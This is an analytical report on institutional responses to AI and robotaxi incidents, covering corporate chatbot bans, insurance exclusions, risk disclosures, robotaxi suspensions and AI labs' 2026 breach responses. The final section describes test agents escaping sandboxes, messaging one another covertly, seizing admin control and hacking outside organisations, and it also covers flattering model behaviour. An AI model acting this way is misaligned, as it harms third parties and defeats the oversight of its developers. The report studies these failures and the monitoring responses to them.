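Samsung's ban was supposed to be temporary, as Gordon reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023). In August 2023 OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to train on its customers' data by default, which dealt with part of the problem. Samsung encouraged staff to use its own system, Gauss, and relaxed the limits on ChatGPT in stages. Its device division did not officially allow outside chatbots until June 2026, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics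 to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). In *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees*, OpenAI called the resulting contract one of its largest. JPMorgan has also since given its staff an assistant built on outside companies' models.

Two weeks after Samsung's device division ended its ban, the OECD's incident monitor listed the 2023 leak with a June 2026 date in its entry *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026). Anyone counting the monitor's entries by month would mistake it for a new event.

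There is little evidence on how many employees used chatbots despite the bans, partly because a ban can hide the behaviour it is meant to stop. Suppose employees paste confidential text into an approved chatbot 100 times a month, and the company's software detects 90 of these cases. After a ban, they do it 40 times a month on their own phones, where the company detects none. The ban has prevented 60 leaks a month, but managers believe it has prevented all of them.

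Security officers received more careful advice in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* urged them to look past talk of "rogue" AI. Katie Barnett, a director at the consultancy Toro Solutions, pointed to weaknesses that security teams deal with every day, such as vulnerable software, excessive permissions and exposed credentials. The main difference was that an AI agent can exploit these weaknesses much faster than a person and without constant direction.

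This advice addresses the causes of the breach, so it would also help against human attackers. But some of the quoted experts work for security companies, so they have an interest in recommending more security. One of them, Mark Molyneux of Commvault, also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, a problem that patching software does not fix.

### Insurers and the missing loss data

Insurers can put more pressure on a company than an alert can, because they decide which of its losses they will cover. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI. Read literally, that could include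 a claim against an architect who had used a chatbot to tidy up a report. Insurers that get permission to use an exclusion may not put it in every policy, but lawyers soon warned their clients, as in Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025).

The insurers cited recent lawsuits as evidence, so vivid incidents did influence their case. AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure* lists a $110 million suit over a false statement by Google's AI, a $25 million fraud using an imitation of an executive, and a chatbot's pricing error. These cases are a poor basis for setting a premium, because a sum demanded in a lawsuit is not yet a loss, and the list omits how many insured companies used AI without making a claim. Car insurers can calculate rates from decades of claims and a known number of insured cars, but insurers lack a comparable record for a technology this new.

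Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes a deeper fear, independent of any of these incidents, of correlated losses, in which one fault harms many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI error this year. The expected total loss is $10 million whether or not the errors are independent, but the insurer's risk is greater if they tend to happen together.

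| | Independent errors | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99 million |
| Chance of losing $1 billion | Practically zero | 1% |

An insurer holding $25 million is almost certainly safe if errors are independent, but if they come from a shared fault, it has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and is ruined in the other. Many companies now rely on the same few models, so it is reasonable to worry about shared faults, although real risks lie somewhere between the two columns. None of the listed incidents is an example of a shared fault, since each was a single loss, which a large insurer can absorb.

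A limit on total payouts from any one fault would address the shared risk more precisely than an exclusion for all uses of AI. The broad exclusion leaves companies to bear ordinary, independent losses too, and deprives the insurer of the claims data it needs to price them. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward good practice instead. They could, for example, charge less to companies that test their systems, but they would need to know which tests reduce losses.

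### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must disclose material risks in their filings, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. If companies learned from AI incidents, their filings should change afterwards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or security flaws, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

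| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. When a company had not disclosed the risk beforehand, it disclosed it afterwards in only 9 percent of cases (99 of 1,049). Only 1 percent of all incidents led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved.

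Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first kind of risk in its filings but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for.

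The study also tested whether companies copied early disclosers. Microsoft disclosed five types of AI risk in 2018, but at the end of 2022 none of the five was disclosed by more than 5 percent of companies. After ChatGPT's release, companies began disclosing many types together. The share that disclosed at least one AI harm rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 972 times a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time, only 6 percent came within a year of a similar incident at that company.

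This pattern suggests that companies reacted to a shared event rather than gradually copying one another. But the same pattern would appear if law firms had advised all their clients at about the same time, which the study did not test. Incidents at other companies preceded 98 percent of first disclosures, but this is weak evidence that companies learned from others, because such incidents were so common that almost any disclosure would have followed one.

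The study measures only what companies told investors. A company may fix a fault without telling investors, or warn about one in general terms without fixing it. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Still, the results count against the idea that when a company warns investors, it is usually because of its own incidents.

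### Copying quickly and copying well

Copying other companies' precautions is often sensible when facts are scarce. Suppose a chatbot saves a company $20,000 a week but has a 5 percent chance of exposing trade secrets worth $5 million. Banning it for four weeks while engineers investigate costs $80,000 and avoids an expected loss of $250,000. A small company that cannot afford an investigation can wait for a larger company to finish its own.

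The same ban becomes wasteful if nobody revisits it. If the engineers find that the chance of exposure is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000, while keeping the ban for three years costs more than $3 million. A company that copied another company's ban is more likely to keep it too long, because it may never hear why the other company lifted it.

Some copied precautions take so little effort that they hardly need a review. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, and every lawyer should do it whether or not an AI system was involved. But a rule based on a famous case may miss more common errors or newer ones. Lawyers who learned to distrust ChatGPT may trust specialist research tools too much, although a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that these tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

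Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a brief containing nonexistent quotations. After the error was discovered, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Every case he cited was real, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the errors.

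## Robotaxi crashes and the power to suspend

Lawyers and insurers can persuade a company to change its practices, but a regulator that issues permits can order its cars off the road. Robotaxi companies are unusually easy to stop because each one controls its whole fleet and can call every car back within hours.

Officials may suspend a fleet after a crash because of the injury, the failure rate the crash suggests, or the company's conduct afterwards. These reasons call for different remedies. A braking fault needs a repair, while a company that hides evidence may need outside supervision even if its cars are safe.

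### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The next day, Uber halted its road tests in every city. On 26 March, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's right to test in Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate or punish. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact.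 Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people who supervise a machine stop watching it closely. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the video that would have shown whether they were paying attention. The investigators traced these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. They said that Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing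 outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, also contributed to the crash.

Ducey had none of these findings when he acted, but he did have a police video, released on 21 March, in which the operator looked down and the car did not appear to slow. Tempe's police chief had said soon after the crash that it would have been hard to avoid, which the NTSB later contradicted. Because the early evidence conflicted, a pause was a way to find out, without much disruption, whether every Uber test car shared the fault.

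The death justified an investigation, but the reason to suspend Uber's testing was the risk to other people. Uber's cars had driven only about 3 million miles, and one death in such a short record can nearly triple a reasonable estimate of the risk, as in the earlier example of a novel driving system. Ducey's loss of trust concerned Uber's competence, since he did not accuse the company of concealing the crash. The suspension was proportionate on this evidence.

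Arizona did too little about the wider hazard. Before the crash, the state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and the NTSB found that it still had none in November 2019. Another company with a distracted operator could have begun testing the week after Uber stopped. The city of Tempe did more about its own part of the problem. It removed a decorative brick path on the median that looked like a place to cross, put rocks there instead, and added signs telling pedestrians not to cross.

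Uber closed its Arizona operation that May but resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, and sold the self-driving unit two years later, so the suspension alone did not end the programme. Uber also put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB welcomed these changes, which Uber could have made before the fatal crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco

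On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the collision, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise also left the dragging out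 of an early written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety.

The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The injury was severe, but a human driver caused the first impact, so punishing Cruise for the whole injury would have been unfair. The dragging mattered for prevention because any car in the fleet might have done the same after a similar collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November to change the software, and it was reasonable to keep the cars off the road until the change was made.

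The DMV did not publish a crash rate to support its decision. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists 32 driverless Cruise crashes in San Francisco that were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. It gives no rate because Cruise had not published suitable mileage. Human drivers in the area had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Cruise would have needed to drive about 13 million miles there to match their rate. In autumn 2023 it claimed about 5 million driverless miles across all its cities. If that figure was right, its cars crashed at least two and a half times as often as the average human driver, although many of their miles were at night in a dense city centre. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, by the same method, was 1.56 crashes per million miles.

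The incomplete disclosure gave the DMV its best reason to suspend the permits. Regulators get most of what they know about a company's cars from the company's own reports, and they can't judge a count of failures if they can't tell how many the company left out. When a company fails to mention that its car dragged a woman along the street, regulators have good reason to doubt its other reports, and it makes little difference whether the employees meant to deceive anyone.

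Cruise paused driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 for a false one, far less than the cost of keeping a fleet idle.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were "sufficient to reduce public confidence and shut down" the programmes, but General Motors might have made the same choice later without a crash. The suspension was not necessarily excessive, because the DMV had left open a route to reinstatement. But the closure shows that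 an open-ended suspension can do far more damage than officials intend, particularly to a company that is still losing money.

### Tesla and the slower federal process

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising such systems can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust them too much. The NTSB found much the same problem in Tempe, but the response to Autopilot took years instead of days.

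| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | A Tesla driver using Autopilot dies in Florida when the car hits a truck |
| January 2017 | NHTSA closes its first investigation without finding a defect |
| August 2021 | NHTSA opens another investigation after 11 crashes at emergency scenes, covering about 765,000 cars |
| June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation and extends it to about 830,000 cars |
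| December 2023 | Tesla recalls just over 2 million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers |
| April 2024 | NHTSA closes the investigation and opens a new one into whether the recall worked |

The second investigation took 28 months to produce a recall. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

The law caused part of the delay. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA had no permit to suspend. It had to build a case that the cars were defective, and Tesla could answer that drivers were responsible for watching the road. Switching off Autopilot would also have affected hundreds of thousands of people who had paid for it, while the Arizona and California suspensions each stopped one company's fleet.

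The death toll does not prove that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla's customers drove billions of miles with it, largely on highways, where crashes are less frequent, and federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. But the case for better driver monitoring did not depend on that comparison. In 2017, after the Florida crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla could deliver much of the eventual remedy as a software update, with little inconvenience to drivers who were already paying attention. Waiting more than six years was an underreaction, even though the later doubts about the recall suggest an earlier one might not have prevented many deaths.

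### The cat and the dog

After a Waymo car killed the cat KitKat in October 2025, neither of California's robotaxi regulators suspended the company's permits. The main political response was Jackie Fielder's proposal for county votes on robotaxis. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that a Waymo also hit a small, unleashed dog, that a passenger described the collision on Reddit, and that the animals' deaths led to protests.

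Suspending Waymo would have been hard to justify on any of the grounds that applied to Cruise. The pets' deaths distressed people, but they revealed little about the danger to humans beyond a possible blind spot under the car. Nobody could say whether Waymo's cars hit more pets than human drivers do, because crash records leave out most of the animals that people run over. Waymo also acknowledged both collisions. The regulators' restraint was reasonable, though testing for the blind spot would have been worthwhile.

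### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. The two most useful comparisons cover different periods and define crashes differently.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| IIHS, crashes with nonfatal injuries, 2021–24 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
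| Waymo, crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The IIHS figures cover about 50 million driverless miles, and Waymo's cover 271.3 million. The intervals in the last two rows are approximate, calculated from Waymo's totals as if the human rates were known exactly. The last row is based on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

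All four intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. Teoh and colleagues had to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, based on written descriptions, many of which lacked detail. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo has not entered.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the area is 1.27. Waymo adjusts its benchmark upwards to account for unreported crashes and the busier streets where its cars drive. These adjustments are sensible in principle, but they make the company look better, and readers have to trust the model behind them. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47 percent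 below the human one. There is therefore little doubt that Waymo has an advantage in San Francisco, though its size is uncertain. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) notes that inconsistent police reporting may also explain why the IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds in the city.

Empty cars complicate the comparison further. No one was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crash sample, so there were fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. If the same had been true in the IIHS study, Waymo would have had about 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, which is 37 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent. The 37 percent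 figure is fairer when a robotaxi replaces a trip in someone's own car, but too harsh when it replaces a taxi, which also drives empty between fares.

Streetsblog's headline makes a different objection, that human drivers set too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If Waymo's cars beat that average, replacing average drivers with them would reduce crashes, but a regulator can still require the company to fix a fault when it could do so cheaply. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, makes the opposite complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both points are fair, and a regulator can address both by making the repair a condition of the permit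 while letting the fleet keep running.

### Deaths are too rare to measure quickly

The IIHS found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a 33 percent chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore encouraging, but only weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers.

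The distance a fleet must drive to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers depends on how many fatal crashes it has over that distance.

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

By late 2025, Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, neither of which they appear to have caused. Both still count because the human figure also includes drivers who were not at fault. With those crashes included, 271 million miles was not quite enough to tell whether Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. Serious injuries are more frequent, so they give an earlier indication, and Waymo does very well on that measure. But the relationship between injuries and deaths may differ for a machine that never drives drunk at high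 speed and may fail in ways a person would not.

Software updates add to the difficulty. An update that introduced a fault causing one extra death every 20 million miles on average would make the fleet far more dangerous, yet the fleet would have a 61 percent chance of driving its next 10 million miles without such a death.

### Faults that leave no crash behind

Most of Waymo's regulatory trouble in 2026 concerned behaviour that rarely or never appears in crash rates. One exception was a collision with a 9-year-old in a school zone. The child suffered minor injuries, and the NTSB is investigating.

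The clearest example of a fault without a crash is Waymo's failure to stop for school buses. Its cars drove past stopped buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, saying it had installed corrected software by 17 November. In November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began to investigate whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that 17 November date. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so a crash rate would not have revealed the fault, although a child crossing in front of a stopped bus could have died. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, by most estimates tens of millions of times a year, but a company can correct thousands of cars at once and should be able to do better.

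Waymo had similar trouble with closed freeway lanes. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some drove into construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Three more vehicles entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later the DMV barred the company from California's freeways. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department also cited a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another highway, and that a driver's video of the incident was popular.

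Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents, and Waymo had not concealed them. The published crash rates cannot be used to defend Waymo here, because both comparisons exclude freeways. The best reason for the restriction was that the fault had returned after a recall meant to fix it. The video may have added to the pressure, but the DMV cited a series of incursions, and another could kill a road worker.

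The restriction was also much narrower than the suspension of Cruise. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the ban will end when the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo chose to stop freeway trips in its other markets too. Some passengers will now take longer routes or ride with human drivers, which also carries risks, but the restriction is a reasonable response to a known fault on one type of road.

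Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and one over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole fleet. The company was still developing the repair for closed lanes when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Another 100 million miles on city streets would not show whether that repair works. The DMV needs to see the cars handle many different lane closures, first on a test track and then on freeways with an attentive person at the wheel.

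## How AI labs responded to the agent breaches of 2026

AI labs need no permit to train or test a model, whereas California could bar Waymo from its freeways. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI and its rivals therefore had to decide for themselves what to stop. Over the next five months they paused training, delayed products and rebuilt their test environments. They also searched their old records and found breaches they had never reported.

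### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI unintentionally attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran each model as a large number of separate agents, which are programs that choose and carry out steps to complete a task. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it includes in customers' versions to measure the models' full ability.

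The agents got past the isolation through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used this service as a message board to leave one another notes, passwords and requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links much of the activity to exercises that may have been impossible. There were 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents searched the internet for answers, and between 11 and 13 July some broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for more. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grading software checked for, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

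OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Dubach (2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped. The known harm was modest, and the breach mattered more as evidence of what such agents could do next time.

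Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, saying that it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a statement that credited both companies' security teams, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until Hugging Face had posted about it. A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, alongside an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

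### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board and moving around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the software service down, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day.

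Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times under the same title (2026).

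The emails alone would be limited evidence of underreaction, given the risk of hindsight bias. They were about monitoring in general and contained no prediction of an attack on another company.

The decision on 27 June is harder to defend, because by then staff had seen the behaviour itself. Stopping would have delayed one OpenAI evaluation. If missing a dangerous run is 20 times worse than interrupting a harmless one, the right choice is to stop whenever the chance of danger is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The agents were already exchanging messages and moving through the network without permission, so the chance of danger was surely higher than that.

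Better monitoring would also have taken little effort. OpenAI already had software that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerted staff to signs of misconduct. It used the software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it was, since OpenAI has improved it with the benefit of hindsight. But OpenAI underreacted by not using a tool it already had on a test of hacking ability run with the safeguards off, which was worth doing even before anyone knew how the test would end.

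CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers found in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses nearly two months before the July attack. An investigation in May might also have given Hugging Face some warning of the attack.

### How one breach uncovered others

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search the records of its own security tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, and Claude attacked real organisations. One Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.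 The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

Other disclosures followed. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press chronology by Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

| Made public | Incident | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July |
| 30 July | Claude models break into three organisations | From April |
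| 5 August | A Meta model breaks into a company | No date given |
| Early September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May |
| 24 September | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June |
| 25 September | OpenAI's agents use US government websites in unexpected ways | No date given |

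Every incident here with a known date had happened by the middle of July, but to anyone following the news they would have looked like an outbreak that began in July and grew worse through September. OpenAI's wider review of its agents' internet use shows the same pattern. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

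A search of old records can produce such a wave even if incidents are no more frequent than before. Suppose AI labs together have a steady five incidents a month and notice one in ten. After six months they have disclosed three and missed 27. Then a famous breach prompts them to search their logs, where they find 80 percent of the incidents they had missed and 80 percent of that month's five. They announce about 26 incidents that month, roughly 50 times the usual number. The following month they announce four, still eight times the usual number.

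The dates of the disclosures do not show whether breaches were becoming more or less common. The number of breaches may have fallen while disclosures multiplied, because the labs had suspended some of the tests that caused breaches. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. But the rate could have been rising before then. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the breach.

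The disclosures are also related. Irregular, a start-up that builds and runs security tests, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and said that Meta's arose from the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The three labs' announcements are therefore weaker evidence about AI models in general than three unrelated breaches would be, but they are strong evidence that labs should check their contractors' work.

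Anthropic's later search shows how much an incident rate depends on the denominator. The first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. In August the company found a seventh, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so the rate became seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 3,000 because the wider search included many transcripts from outside security testing, where nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. The earlier rate of one in 23,500 does not represent the risk to ordinary customers, who use Claude with its safeguards on and rarely want it to hack a company.

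### What OpenAI stopped

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra, a new model that had played no part in the breach. On 18 August it announced it had put a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it described its changes as a response to the breach and, separately, to Astra. Before the breach, OpenAI had adopted a written safety policy that committed it to pausing development of any model that posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. It classed Astra as such a model, so it had a reason to pause development even without the attack on Hugging Face, though the breach probably added urgency.

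OpenAI's September pause began before the disclosure that appeared to cause it. OpenAI announced the pause on 26 September, the day after disclosing that its agents had used government websites in unexpected ways. But its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and says it began after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Employees' warnings in the spring had not changed the schedule.

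OpenAI's new rules deal with several of the failures that preceded the breach. Since August the company has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the run continue after confirming what the agents were doing. By November OpenAI had also cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

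OpenAI had reversed course even faster in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Millions of people could see the fault, and restoring the previous version was easy. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI could see the agents' message board. The cases are otherwise alike. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because its other tests and users' ratings looked good.

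### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that after the July review, the company suspended outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and halted its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built software that blocks attempts to escape a sandbox before they run. It also asked its testing partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

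Anthropic had taken precautions well before the July disclosures. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after automated checks had fallen behind, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures suggest that labs sometimes act before a scandal, but they focused on training and on protecting Anthropic's own systems. The company admits that they missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the public incidents drew attention to this neglected hazard.

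In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. Anthropic will wait at least six weeks, until January, before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

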